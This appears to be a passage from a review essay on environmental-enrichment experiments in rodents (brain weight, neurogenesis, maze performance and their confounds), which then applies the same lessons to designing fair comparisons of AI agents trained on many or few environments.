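Across both experiments, with 22 rats per condition, the observers' cortex was only 0.5% heavier than the IC cortex, a nonsignificant difference. The EC cortex was 4.2% heavier than the IC cortex and 3.7% heavier than the observers'. The observers also behaved like IC rats. In a cross-shaped box with side compartments to explore, they made fewer entries than EC rats on both days of testing and seemed even more reluctant to explore than IC rats.

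Observers had the noise and light of the busy room, the smell of other rats, frequent disturbance and a changing view, so this result means that none of these is enough to produce the EC effect. The Berkeley group had separately found the usual differences after moving IC rats into the same room as EC rats, which is further evidence that the quiet IC room was not responsible.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the observers' cages had only about three-fifths of the floor area of the IC cages, so the extra confinement might have cancelled a small benefit from watching. Henderson's results with bare cages make this less likely, at least in mice. Second, the observers lacked several things, including touch, free movement and control over what they met next. A yoked learner, which receives another learner's experience without choosing the actions, would isolate the effect of control.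 The observers were not yoked in this sense, because watching from a mesh cage is a very different experience from climbing a ladder.

### Sight, handling and stress

The largest EC effects were in the visual part of the cortex, which suggested that sight might cause them. In *Effects of Complex Environment and Blindness on Rat Brain* (1962), Krech, Rosenzweig and Bennett removed the eyes of some rats at weaning and kept blind and sighted brothers in enriched or isolated housing for about 80 days. They ran two experiments with eleven litters each. In the second, an assistant taped over the eye region of every head so that the technician would not know which brains came from blind rats.

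Enriched housing affected blind rats in the same pattern as sighted rats, and by a similar amount. Even their visual cortex was heavier after enriched housing. Blindness itself made the visual cortex lighter and the area for touch heavier, but it did not significantly change the effect of housing. Eleven litters are too few to rule out a moderate reduction, but the effect clearly does not require sight. Ferchmin and colleagues also mention typical EC–IC differences in rats without a sense of smell. The senses may still matter, since a rat missing one sense can presumably explore with the others. A blind rat could feel a ladder with its paws and whiskers, for example.

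Handling, exercise and stress also failed to explain the effects of enriched housing. The Berkeley group tested handling and exercise in its earliest experiments, and later work supported its findings. Bennett and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats had to climb the side of the cage and hang upside down to gnaw their food. This did not change the weight of the cortex or its RNA/DNA ratio, although EC changed both in other rats at the same time.

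Stress might have explained the brain differences between EC and IC rats, since isolation could distress IC rats and crowding could distress EC rats. Prolonged stress would be expected to enlarge the adrenal glands, but Rosenzweig and Bennett report that neither group had larger adrenals than SC rats. Stressing rats every day for 30 days changed the weight of their adrenals but not the brain differences between EC and IC. The differences also appeared in rats without a pituitary gland, which controls the adrenals. So hormones from the pituitary-adrenal system may accompany the effect in some animals, but they are not needed to produce it.

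### How much exposure, and for how long

Part-time enrichment was enough to produce the effects, and Diamond and colleagues put the minimum at about an hour of active exploration a day for a few weeks. This helps separate causes, because a rat that spends one hour a day in EC and 23 in an ordinary cage has much the same sleeping quarters and routine as a control rat.

The effect of longer exposure varied by brain region. In the part of the cortex that handles touch, Diamond and colleagues found a significant EC–IC difference in depth after 30 days but not after 80. In the visual area, they found a significant difference at both durations. They suggest that some regions respond for a time and then the two groups converge.

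Other evidence makes the decline less certain. Ferchmin, Eterovic and Caputto (1970), in *Studies of brain weight and RNA content after short periods of exposure*, followed rats for up to 60 days and found that the difference in cerebral weight was still growing slowly in the last phase. RNA per gram of tissue rose in EC rats during the early phase of rapid growth but showed no definite difference afterward. Cummins, Walsh and Budtz-Olsen (1973), in *Environmentally-induced Changes in the Brains of Elderly Rats*, objected that the evidence for a peak at 30 days came from experiments lasting at most 160 days, a fairly short part of a rat's life.

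If the decline is real, one possible reason is that the enriched cage stops being new. At the rate the Berkeley group rotated its objects, a rat would encounter each object roughly seven times in its first month. To test this, an experimenter could keep adding new objects to the collection for half of the rats after day 30 and see whether their brains still converged with those of IC rats.

### Running and new neurons

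The Berkeley group had good reason to dismiss exercise as the cause of a heavier cortex, but later researchers found that exercise was the main reason enriched housing increases the number of new neurons in the hippocampus. This structure is important for memory and continues to produce some new neurons in adult rodents. Many of the newer enriched cages contained a running wheel. Van Praag and colleagues linked running to the growth of new neurons in 1999. Kobilo and colleagues in 2011 and Mustroph and colleagues in 2012 separated running from the other contents of the cage and found that running accounted for most of the increase. The review *A Runner's High for New Neurons?* also identifies access to a wheel as the most important factor.

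However, a wheel is also an object, and a mouse may benefit from having something to climb on. The usual solution is to give control animals a wheel or disc that doesn't turn. *Untangling the Influences of Voluntary Running, Environmental Complexity, Social Housing and Stress* notes that few earlier studies had done this, and reports that running was still the principal stimulus when the control cages had a locked disc. Among rats given only saline, *The impact of voluntary wheel-running exercise on hippocampal neurogenesis and behaviours* found about 31% more dividing cells in those with a free wheel than in those with a locked one. After cell division, a new cell still has to survive and become a neuron.

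*A Runner's High for New Neurons?* reports that animals that run further generally produce more new neurons. Running on a stiff wheel gives similar gains over a shorter distance, so effort may matter more than distance. After a month or more, limiting the hours of access to the wheel produces more cell division than leaving it available all day.

Enrichment without a running wheel also has effects, so running does not account for all of them. The 2026 review *Influence of environmental enrichment on rodents’ brains* describes an experiment by Monteiro and colleagues on mice living in groups of five. After seven days, mice with shelters, cardboard rolls, toys and ribbons had about 600 new neurons per square millimetre, compared with about 400 in groups without them. The listed furnishings do not include a wheel, but the enriched mice had larger cages and may have moved more. The same review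 describes a rat experiment with a similar gain, from 800 to 1,200 labelled cells per square millimetre. In that experiment, the enriched cage had running wheels and the control rats lived alone, so the result is weak evidence about which component was responsible.

*RNA-Sequencing Reveals Unique Transcriptional Signatures of Running and Running-Independent Environmental Enrichment* provides better evidence that running and complex housing act separately. Some mice had a disc they could run on, some had a locked disc, and some had a locked disc together with companions and tunnels. Compared with the locked disc alone, running and complex housing changed the activity of two non-overlapping sets of genes in the part of the hippocampus where new neurons form. Running mainly affected genes involved in growth and in connections between neurons, while complex housing affected the material around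 the cells. If enrichment worked only by getting mice to exercise, complex housing should have produced a weaker version of the running pattern.

These findings are compatible with the Berkeley ones because the Berkeley group measured the weight and chemistry of the cortex, while the later researchers counted cells and measured gene activity in the hippocampus. The Berkeley exercise controls also involved climbing for food and water, which is much less demanding than hours on a wheel, so heavy exercise might still have changed the cortex.

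### One component for one outcome, another for the next

Behavioural tests also differ on which components of enriched housing matter. Rosenzweig and colleagues describe a test in which rats learn a visual rule and then have to reverse it. Rats from groups of three did as well as EC rats, and both did better than isolated rats, so on this test alone, company could account for the whole benefit. In the Lashley III maze, rats from groups of three made about as many errors as isolated rats, and only EC rats did better. On the Hebb–Williams maze, a series of different barrier problems, living in a group of twelve gave no significant benefit over ordinary housing unless the cage also contained objects.

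The observer rats raise a similar difficulty. Ferchmin and colleagues point to two experiments from 1952 in which rats lived in mesh cages inside a larger, furnished one and later ran mazes. In Hymovitch's experiment, the mesh-cage rats made almost as few errors as rats that had roamed freely. In Forgays and Forgays's, they did clearly worse than the free rats, though most of the mesh-cage groups did better than rats from closed cages. Watching alone may therefore help with some problems even if it doesn't make the cortex heavier. Twenty years later, nobody had explained why the two experiments disagreed.

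Housing can also change the weight of the cortex without improving problem-solving, or improve problem-solving without changing the weight of the cortex. The rats from the outdoor pit had the heaviest cortex of any group that Rosenzweig and colleagues compared with EC, but their time outdoors did not improve their performance in the Lashley III maze. Collins (1970), in *Experimental modification of brain weight and behavior in mice*, found that enriched mice learned a discrimination task faster than isolated mice and mastered more reversals of it, although the two groups' cortices did not differ in weight. Researchers therefore have to test problem-solving directly to know whether a particular kind of housing has improved it.

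## Whether enriched animals solve unfamiliar problems better

Donald Hebb raised some rats at home as pets and compared them with rats from ordinary laboratory cages. The pets were free to roam the house, according to the review *Traumatic brain injury and post-acute decline*, and they did better on a series of problems. Hebb published the result in 1947 and concluded that the pets' richer early life had made them "better able to profit by new experiences at maturity". Four decades of later experiments only partly support this claim about general ability.

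### The Hebb–Williams maze

Hebb distrusted ordinary maze learning as a measure of intelligence because a rat can do badly at it through timidity or lack of appetite. In 1946 he and Kenneth Williams introduced a test of many short problems, like a human intelligence test. Rabinovitch (1949) standardised a new series of problems in a master's thesis, and the version he published with Enger Rosvold in 1951 became the usual one.

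*Problem-Solving by Mature Rats as Conditioned by the Length* (Eingold, 1956) describes the procedure. The maze is a square box with a wire-mesh lid, an entrance at one corner and food at the opposite corner. Lines divide the floor into 36 squares, and the experimenter makes each problem by standing barriers along some of the lines. A hungry rat first practises on six easy patterns until it makes nine runs in a total of 60 seconds on each of two patterns in a row. It then gets twelve test patterns, one a day, with eight runs at each. The observer counts an error whenever both forefeet cross into a marked error zone, and the rat's score is its total errors over all twelve patterns.

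Healthy rats that take the test twice get similar scores, with a correlation of about 0.80. The test therefore measures something stable, but a rat could do badly both times because it is always nervous.

The twelve test patterns are new to the rat, but the box and the location of the food are the same as in practice. In AI terms, the patterns are new instances of an environment the rat has already trained in, so the Hebb–Williams maze is an in-distribution test even for a rat from a bare cage.

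### What the rats could see and touch

Hebb's pets were probably tamer than the caged rats, which could explain their higher scores. Hebb replied that the caged rats should then have caught up as they got used to being tested, but the pets' lead grew. Hymovitch (1952), whose experiments Eingold recounts, addressed the objection more directly by not handling any of his rats from the age of about 27 days, when they entered their cages, until maze training began at 79 days.

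Twenty of these rats lived in a large box with ramps, blind alleys and small enclosures. Eight lived in mesh cages that Hymovitch moved from place to place, mostly inside the large box. Six lived in enclosed running wheels, and six in "stovepipes", which were covered metal cylinders eight inches across. The mesh-cage rats did nearly as well as the rats in the large box, and both groups clearly did better than the wheel and stovepipe rats, which did about equally well. Seeing varied surroundings seemed to help, while exercise didn't seem to, but with only six rats each in the wheel and stovepipe groups, Hymovitch could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the wheel.

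Forgays and Forgays (1952) tried to find out what in the view mattered. They built a four-storey cage with mesh cages on every floor. Depending on the floor, the mesh-cage rats could see free rats with playthings, free rats without playthings, playthings alone, or neither. The free rats with playthings scored best, and the free rats without playthings came second. Among the mesh-cage rats, those that watched free rats without playthings did no better than rats from closed cages, and those with nothing to watch did better than both groups. It is hard to explain why a view of an empty floor would help more than a view of other rats. Forgays and Forgays mention that some free rats liked to lie on top of the mesh cages and blocked the view, and that they had put three rats in each mesh cage, whereas Hymovitch had put in one.

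Both 1952 experiments included a further test whose results count against general ability. Dell (1992), in a thesis that reviews the behavioural literature, reports that when Hymovitch turned the maze by 90 degrees, the free rats made significantly more errors than the stovepipe rats. Forgays and Forgays found the same reversal. The free rats had apparently learned to steer by landmarks in the room, which no longer lined up with the maze after it was turned. Landmarks can't explain the whole advantage, because when Ravizza and Herschberger (1966) hid the room behind a black cloth, rats that had grown up with little chance to move about still did worse.

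### How much practice the cage provided

An enriched cage may give animals practice for the test. Hymovitch's large box had blind alleys. Berkeley's EC rats spent half an hour a day in a box of changing barriers that was very nearly a Hebb–Williams maze. After a month, an EC rat would have encountered about thirty barrier patterns before it started the official practice problems, while its IC brother would have encountered none.

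Rats accumulate practice even faster when the maze is part of their housing. Bennett and colleagues timed six rats in maze cages and found that they crossed a new pattern of barriers an average of 11 times in the first hour. At only 11 crossings a day, a rat would make more than 300 in a month. A good Hebb–Williams score from such a rat would be weak evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems.

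Some results suggest that practice is not the whole explanation. Bingham and Griffiths (1952) furnished one large cage with a ramp, a raised path and a swinging door, and another with a broken chair, a box and a broken cage. Rats from both learned a different kind of maze faster than restricted rats, and the choice of furniture made no difference. In the Forgays experiment, the free rats without playthings had no tunnels or blind alleys to practise in, but they still beat the mesh-cage rats.

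Eingold tested the question another way, by dividing 15 litters of seven rats among seven groups. Six groups spent 10 or 20 days in a furnished cage at different ages, and the seventh never did. If the rats were simply carrying over habits from the furnished cage, the groups that had left it most recently should have done best, but they did no better than the controls. Only the groups that had been there in the middle period, at an average age of 55 days, made significantly fewer errors. This is decent but not very strong evidence against simple carry-over, because each group had at most 15 rats and Eingold made all 21 possible comparisons between groups, of which about one should be significant by chance. The importance of age is also doubtful, because Dell cites six later Berkeley experiments in which rats that entered EC at 85 days or older still did better than rats from standard cages.

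Other experiments show that an enriched rat's advantage depends on how much the test resembles what the rat has already experienced. Forgus (1954) let some rats see and explore a furnished cage, and let others only see it from behind glass. The rats behind glass were better at telling shapes apart, presumably because they had had to rely on sight alone. Dell also describes a 1986 dissertation by Van Woerden, in which EC rats learned to choose between cues faster than IC rats if both groups had encountered the cues beforehand, but no faster if the cues were new. That result, if right, conflicts with Hebb's theory, which predicts that enrichment should help most when the cues are new.

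A more demanding test of flexibility gave a better result for enrichment. The dissertation *Effects of early environmental conditions on problem-solving in rats* (1968) tested 100 rats in a maze with several routes to food. The experimenter blocked the first route, and the block's position determined whether the second was still worth trying. The enriched rats adapted better than the deprived ones. Although the test was still a maze, it required more than running quickly through a familiar kind of corridor.

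### Curiosity, fear and needless detours

An error in the Hebb–Williams maze is an entry into the wrong part of the box, so a rat that knows the way to the food can still make errors by exploring. Woods (1959) noticed that some rats reached the food, then wandered back through the maze before eating, and each blind alley they entered on the way counted as an error. Zimbardo and Montgomery (1957) had suggested that isolated rats should be expected to explore like this, because a maze is more novel to a rat from a bare cage.

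In a 1960 follow-up, Woods and colleagues found that the rats that explored most also made the most errors. In 1961 they gave restricted rats a strong competing motive to reach the food, and these rats then did as well as the free ones. Reid and colleagues (1968) got the same result with very hungry rats that had a great deal of preliminary training. These experiments are a serious problem for Hebb's interpretation, because hunger is unlikely to have given the restricted rats an ability they lacked.

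Dell and Rose (1986) found a different pattern. Their EC and IC rats improved at the same rate, but the IC rats levelled off at a worse score because they kept making detours they no longer needed. The two groups reared up on their hind legs about equally often, so the IC rats did not seem more curious. Dell and Rose concluded that isolated rats are bad at dropping a habit. This fits experiments in which rats earn food only by waiting between lever presses. When Ough and colleagues required a 20-second wait, isolated rats pressed too often and earned less food. In *Simple and complex learning in rats reared socially or in isolation*, Hitt and Gerall similarly found that isolated rats did better than social rats when a task needed one response and worse when it involved a competing response.

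Fear can also lower a score. Harris, D'Eath and Healy (2009), listed in Bailey's *Stress and memory* (2015), attribute enriched rats' better spatial performance to less wall-hugging during the test. The review *Environmental enrichment for laboratory rats and mice* reports that enriched rodents are generally less anxious and fearful, and explore more. The apparent conflict with Woods, whose restricted rats explored more, may reflect differences between the tests. Fear may keep a rat from exploring enough to find what it needs, while curiosity may lower its score in a maze with marked blind alleys by making it explore too much. Enriched housing could improve scores in both cases without improving the rat's reasoning.

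Being calm is part of coping with a strange place, so a difference in calmness between the groups isn't a flaw if the question is whether enriched rats cope better there. But to test whether enriched rats are better at working out solutions, experimenters first have to make the groups equally calm and equally hungry. When they do, the enriched rats' advantage often shrinks or disappears.

### Which tasks show an advantage

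Dell counted the results published up to about 1990. The table gives the share in which enriched animals did better than isolated or ordinarily housed ones.

| Type of test | Studies | Enriched animals better |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes of all kinds | 90 | 78% |
| Telling two cues apart | 27 | 37% |
| Reversing a learned choice | 23 | 35% |
| Avoiding something unpleasant | 28 | 32% |

The maze results are the most consistent. Enriched animals did better in 13 of 16 studies with the Lashley III maze, which has four parallel alleys, and isolated animals did better in none. In the second row, enrichment helped in two of the three experiments on choosing by location and in none of the three on choosing by touch.

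This kind of count doesn't measure the size of the advantage, and it gives a study of eight rats the same weight as a study of eighty. An effect can also be real even if only a low percentage of experiments detect it. If enrichment didn't help animals tell cues apart, about one experiment in forty should significantly favour enriched animals by chance. Ten of the 27 did, and none favoured isolated animals. Either enrichment helps somewhat and most of the experiments were too small to detect it, or many researchers didn't publish null results.

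Scoring bias is another possibility. Krech, Rosenzweig and Bennett complained in 1962 that in early experiments testing whether rats could tell cues apart, the experimenters knew how each rat had been housed. An observer who knows this can easily favor one group when deciding whether two paws have crossed a line.

Their own 1962 experiment used a row of four choice points, each with a lit alley and a dark alley. The rats had spent 30 days in EC or IC after weaning. They were first trained to choose the lit alley every time, until they made at most one error in 20 choices. Then the correct alley alternated between dark and lit for 18 days. The two groups learned the first rule equally well, but the EC rats did better at the reversals. The EC rats seem to have been more flexible, which agrees with the other evidence that isolated rats persist in old habits.

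The Berkeley group repeated the result in 1970, but only in rats that entered the enriched (EC) or impoverished (IC) condition at weaning. When rats were housed in these conditions from day 60 to day 90, the IC rats did significantly better than the EC rats. Dell found no explanation for this in the literature. Ordinary social housing was enough for good scores on reversals, so early isolation probably impaired the rats that entered IC at weaning.

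The effect of enrichment depends on the animal as well as the task. In *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, Cooper and Zubek (1958) compared a strain of rats that was good at mazes with one that was bad at them. Enriched housing raised the bad strain to the level of the good one but didn't improve the good strain. Restricted housing worsened only the good strain's performance. The test may have been too easy to show any improvement in the good strain and too hard to show any decline in the bad one. Enrichment may sometimes do harm. In *Sex-Dependent Effects of Environmental Enrichment on Spatial Memory and Brain-Derived Neurotrophic Factor*, normal male mice seemed to have worse spatial memory after enrichment, though the drop was significant only in mice that had also received a stress hormone.

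Few of these experiments directly manipulated variety. Dell reports that changing the objects in an enriched cage more often made no significant difference to Hebb–Williams scores. Brown and King (1971) separated the effects of variety, amount of stimulation and formal training on rats' ability to tell patterns apart. Variety improved the scores, while amount of stimulation and formal training had little effect. This is the closest of these experiments to the question about AI agents, but it is a single experiment with one kind of test.

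### Forty identical mice in one enclosure

All these comparisons treat an enriched cage as a single experience that its residents share. Freund and colleagues tested this assumption in *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice* (2013) by putting 40 inbred mice into one enclosure for three months. National Geographic describes the enclosure as six feet square and six feet tall, with five levels, glass tubes, nesting boxes and flower pots. Each mouse had a radio tag in its neck, and antennas throughout the enclosure recorded where it went.

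The researchers summarised each mouse's movements as its **roaming entropy**, which measures how evenly it spread its time over the enclosure. If there are $k$ antennas and a mouse spends a share $p_j$ of its time near antenna $j$, then

$$RE=-\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\ln p_j .$$

A mouse that stays at one antenna scores 0, and one that divides its time equally among all the antennas scores 1. With 20 antennas, a mouse that divides its time equally between two of them scores about 0.23.

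The mice increasingly differed in how much they explored, although they had the same genes and lived in the same enclosure. Those that covered more ground also had more new neurons in the hippocampus. The review *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* says that roaming could explain 20% of the differences in new neurons, but leaves open how far the new neurons cause the mice to diverge. These results measure movement and cell growth, so they do not show that the mice that explored more were better at solving problems.

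They do show that a list of a cage's contents poorly describes what each animal got from it. Two EC rats from the same cage could have had very different amounts of enrichment, which may be one reason some EC rats at Berkeley had cortices no heavier than those of their isolated brothers. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* reports that enrichment made female mice differ more from each other in some traits but not in others. An experimenter who compares only group averages would miss this change in variability.

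The divergence has appeared in other enclosures. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* describes 18 mice living in a large enclosure called Souris City, which came to differ in where they spent their time and how much of it they spent alone. In *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, researchers tracked 38 enriched mice for 12 weeks and picked out two groups of 15. One group kept roaming at a steady rate, while the other roamed less and less. The enclosure had presumably stopped offering the second group much that was new well before the experiment ended.

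## What a matched comparison of training environments can hold equal

Psychologists could rarely give one rat more varied surroundings than another without also giving it more exercise, company or practice. AI researchers have much finer control because they can program exactly how many puzzles an agent gets and which environments the puzzles come from. But they still can't change the number of environments without changing something else as well.

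Suppose an agent trains on $K$ environments and gets $n$ samples from each, where a sample is one puzzle or episode that the agent works on in training. The total is

$$N = K \times n.$$

If the number of environments $K$ increases, a researcher can keep either the total amount of practice $N$ or the amount in each environment $n$ the same, but not both.

### Spreading the budget or adding to it

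In a **fixed-total contrast**, every agent gets the same total number of samples, $N$. For example, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 7,680 samples in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, which is 384 per environment for an agent with 20 environments and about 45 for an agent with 170. This contrast shows whether a developer with a limited budget should spread training across many environments or concentrate it in a few. If the agent with 170 environments copes better with unfamiliar ones, extra data can't be the reason. If it copes worse, variety may be useless, or 45 samples may be too few to learn much from any one environment.

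A **fixed-per-environment contrast** holds $n$, the number of samples per environment, constant. At 256 samples each, 20 environments supply 5,120 samples and 170 supply 43,520. This contrast shows what happens when a developer adds whole environments, with their data, to a collection. If the larger collection produces a worse agent, the cause is not less practice in each environment, but a better agent could result from the added variety or from having 8.5 times as much data.

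So a win for the larger set is more convincing when the total samples match, and a loss is more convincing when the samples per environment match. A researcher with enough compute for another run can also train an agent on 20 environments with the full 43,520 samples, or 2,176 per environment. Comparing this agent with the 170-environment agent shows the effect of spreading the same number of samples over more environments. Comparing it with the 20-environment agent trained on 7,680 samples shows the effect of more data without more variety. If an agent has to make some progress in an environment before it learns anything general there, more variety might well hurt at 7,680 samples and help at 43,520.

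### Samples, repeats and compute

Two agents trained on 7,680 samples each may still have seen quite different numbers of distinct puzzles. Suppose each environment contains only 100. The agent with 20 environments sees 2,000 distinct puzzles and goes through each nearly four times, while the agent with 170 environments can see 7,680 without repeating any. If the second agent does better, the reason may be the additional puzzles rather than the number of environments, and the first agent might have done as well with more puzzles per environment.

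Some collections are so small that an agent would repeat the same levels many times. *AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents 36 environments with 358 levels, about ten each. An agent that took 256 samples per environment from those levels alone would see each level about 26 times. A program that generates new puzzles on demand avoids this repetition, as long as the puzzles really differ. Either way, readers need to know the number of distinct samples as well as the total.

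Equal samples also don't guarantee equal compute, although Zhu and colleagues use the number of samples as a proxy for it. Their agents make 16 attempts at each puzzle, so 7,680 puzzles from any set of environments would mean 122,880 attempts. But some of their environments require a single answer and others a series of moves. Suppose a single answer takes 500 tokens and a series of moves takes 5,000. If 8 of 30 environments require a series of moves, the average would be 1,700 tokens per attempt. If 12 do, the average would be 2,300, or 35% more for the same number of samples.

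Token counts are only a rough measure of arithmetic operations. In most language models, a token late in a long episode takes more operations to process than an early one, because the model compares it with everything that came before. A researcher could instead stop every run after the same number of operations, but then the agents would have worked through different numbers of puzzles. It therefore makes sense to match one quantity and report the others.

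### How much another sample adds

A hundred samples from one environment may be worth less than one sample from each of a hundred environments, and a simple model shows why. Suppose an agent is learning whether to work backward from the goal. This habit helps more in some environments than in others, and within one environment it helps more with some puzzles than with others. Let $s_b^2$ be the variance of this benefit between environments and $s_w^2$ its variance within them. If the agent estimates the average benefit from everything it has seen, the variance of its estimate is

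$$\frac{s_b^2}{K}+\frac{s_w^2}{Kn}.$$

As with extra rats in a shared cage, more puzzles from the same environments shrink only the second term.

To express this as a number of samples, let $r=s_b^2/(s_b^2+s_w^2)$, which is the correlation between two samples from the same environment. If $s^2$ is the total variance, then $s_b^2=rs^2$ and $s_w^2=(1-r)s^2$, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{s^2}{N}\big(1+(n-1)r\big).$$

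If the agent had instead taken $M$ samples from $M$ different environments, the variance would be $s^2/M$. The two are equal when $M$ is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(n-1)r},$$

which statisticians call the **effective sample size**. Medical researchers use the same divisor when they randomise whole clinics or classes, and *Quantifying the Impact of Co-Housing on Murine Aging Studies* applies it to mice that share a cage.

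The table shows the effective sample size for the four possible runs, at two values of $r$.

| Environments | Samples from each | Total samples | Effective size if r = 0.1 | Effective size if r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 384 | 7,680 | 195 | 1,590 |
| 170 | about 45 | 7,680 | 1,418 | 5,327 |
| 20 | 2,176 | 43,520 | 199 | 1,913 |
| 170 | 256 | 43,520 | 1,642 | 12,259 |

With $r=0.1$, spreading 7,680 samples over 170 environments instead of 20 makes the effective sample size about seven times as large. Giving the 20-environment agent nearly six times the data barely increases its effective sample size, which cannot exceed $K/r$, or 200 for 20 environments. With $r=0.01$, the extra data increases the effective sample size much more for the agent with 170 environments.

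These figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't measure any real agent. They assume that the training environments are a random sample of the environments in the test, and that practice in one environment never undoes what the agent learned in another (interference). They also assume that every environment has the same correlation and that the agent only takes an average. The values of $r$ are guesses. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as typical for people taught at the same site, but nobody has a comparable figure for puzzles.

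### Theories in which the number of tasks matters separately

More realistic theories of learning also separate the number of tasks from the number of samples. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, considers a learner that uses early tasks to narrow down the solutions it tries in later ones. For instance, a program learning to recognise handwritten letters might discover that it helps to straighten tilted letters first, which would also help with letters it has not yet studied. Baxter's main theorem guarantees good performance on new tasks only if the learner has had enough tasks and enough examples of each, because it has to learn about the population of tasks as well as each individual task.

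For a neural network that learns features shared by all the tasks, Baxter shows that the examples needed per task grow no faster than

$$a+\frac{b}{K}.$$

Here $a$ reflects what the learner would need if it already knew the right features, and $b$ reflects how hard the features are to find. If $a=40$ and $b=1{,}000$, one task alone needs 1,040 examples, ten tasks need 140 each, and 100 tasks need 50 each. The requirement per task never falls below 40, so the total, $aK+b$, keeps growing as tasks are added. A comparison that fixes the total number of samples therefore risks giving the agent with more environments too little practice in each. With these invented numbers, a budget of 7,680 samples would cover at most 167 environments, and an agent with 170 would be slightly short of practice in all of them.

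The theorem is more useful for describing the trade-off than for choosing actual numbers. For a margin of error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it requires at least 6,400 tasks with at least 6,400 examples each. Those numbers cover the worst case, and real learners often need far less data. Like the effective-sample formula, the theorem assumes that the training tasks come from the same population as the test tasks.

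If the test contains only the tasks the learner trained on, performance depends on the total number of samples. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) gives bounds for this case in terms of that total, the number of tasks multiplied by the samples per task. An in-distribution test may therefore show little benefit from variety even when variety would help with new environments.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) studies **in-context learning**, in which a network learns a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. The paper's model is simple enough to solve almost entirely on paper. Each task is a hidden list of $d$ numbers. A sequence contains example inputs with outputs that depend on those numbers, followed by one more input whose output the network predicts. The network trains on $N$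 sequences built from $K$ tasks, and the tasks repeat if $K$ is smaller than $N$.

Lu and colleagues then compare the network's error on new tasks with its error on the training tasks. A large gap means that the network has memorised. As the amount of data and the number of examples in each sequence grow together, the gap approaches

$$g=\begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\left(1+\dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & \text{if }\kappa<1\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if }\kappa>1,\end{cases}\qquad \kappa=\frac{K}{d},$$

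where $\rho$ is the noise in the outputs and $c$ depends on how fast the two quantities grow relative to each other. If each task has 100 hidden numbers and the network trains on 50 tasks, then with little noise the gap stays near 0.5, on a scale where guessing zero every time gives an error of about 1. No amount of further data on the same 50 tasks closes it. With more than 100 tasks it disappears. The reason is fairly intuitive: fifty tasks can differ from one another in at most fifty directions, so the network learns nothing about how tasks vary in the other fifty. Some steps in the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations agree with the results, and Lu and colleagues found the same change from memorising to generalising in ordinary transformers, the networks behind most language models.

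In their model, more data can also temporarily make a network worse. With no penalty on large weights, the error peaks when the number of sequences equals the number of adjustable weights, which would be about 10,000 in the example, and then falls again. A penalty flattens the peak. If something similar happens in agents, a dip in performance in a comparison that fixes the amount of data per environment could come from the total amount of data rather than the environments.

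Having many training tasks helps little if they are all alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) represented each task as a point on a sphere and drew the training tasks only from a cap around one pole. They varied the cap's reach from 15 to 180 degrees from the pole, where it covers the whole sphere, and trained every network for the same number of steps. When the cap reached less than about 120 degrees, the networks did well on new tasks inside it and badly on tasks outside it. With wider caps, they did about equally well across the whole sphere.

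They then varied both the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and the width of the cap across 480 networks. With too few tasks, the networks failed on new tasks everywhere on the sphere. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they succeeded only on new tasks inside the cap. They needed both many tasks and a wide cap to succeed across the sphere. A count of tasks alone would not distinguish a narrow set of 2,048 from a wide one.

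A cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions, the setting for most of these experiments, and 75% in three, where the threshold was about the same. The networks therefore had to generalize only to the remaining part of the sphere, and all the tasks had the same mathematical form. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, also describes results of this type as applying to narrower settings than in-context learning in general. These results show that the number and spread of tasks can each matter when the amount of data is the same, but not how many environments a web-browsing agent needs.

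*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020) shows that more data from the same tasks can still help with a new task if the training tasks share features with it and meet a formal definition of diversity. Error on the new task then falls as the total number of samples across all training tasks grows. The ceiling of $K/r$ therefore applies to simple averaging, and a learner that finds what its environments have in common may exceed it.

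### What else a larger set may contain

Two agents with equal budgets can differ because of which environments they had rather than how many. Ecologists have argued since the 1990s about a very similar problem in experiments that sow plots with different numbers of plant species and measure how much grows. Huston (1997), in *Hidden treatments in ecological experiments*, re-examined three types of these experiments and concluded that "hidden treatments" had caused gains that other ecologists had credited to diversity. Guo (2011), in *Seed size- and density-related hidden treatments in common biodiversity experiments*, identified one such treatment in four experiments, where the more diverse plots had usually received more seed. The same problem arises in agent training when $N$ grows with $K$.

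Sowing the same amount of seed in every plot would not isolate the effect of diversity, because a plot with more species is more likely to include the one that grows best. Ecologists call this the **sampling effect**, and it applies to agents too. If exactly one environment in a pool of 200 closely resembles the test, a random set of 20 has a 10% chance of including it and a random set of 170 has an 85% chance.

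Training on a single environment closely related to the test environment can raise an agent's score substantially. Zhu and colleagues trained some agents on one environment each and tested them on others. Before this training, their model solved 76.2% of the puzzles in a text environment called spiral_matrix. It solved 93.7% after training on spiral_matrix, 93.0% after training only on a related environment, rotate_matrix, and 83.2% after training on addition tables. If spiral_matrix were the test, a varied training set that happened to include rotate_matrix would look very effective.

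A larger set of training environments is more likely to contain one that resembles the test environment. Whether this is a flaw in the comparison depends on the claim being tested. *On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning* (2021) describes diversity as coverage, where the aim is for every possible new task to resemble at least one training task. On that view, this resemblance is how diversity helps. But people who hope that variety produces a more adaptable agent usually mean that the agent will also cope with environments unlike any it has practised on. Testing this stronger claim requires environments that don't closely resemble any in the training sets.

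Ecologists check for the sampling effect by comparing each mixture with the best single species. *Soil carbon sequestration accelerated by restoration of grassland biodiversity* (Yang, Tilman and colleagues, 2019) reports on plots sown with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 prairie species and followed for more than twenty years. Every plot with 16 species had more root mass than the best species grown alone, so one excellent species can't explain the result. But plots with both legumes and warm-season grasses did better than plots with only one of these groups, whatever the number of species, so part of the apparent benefit of diversity may come from one good combination.

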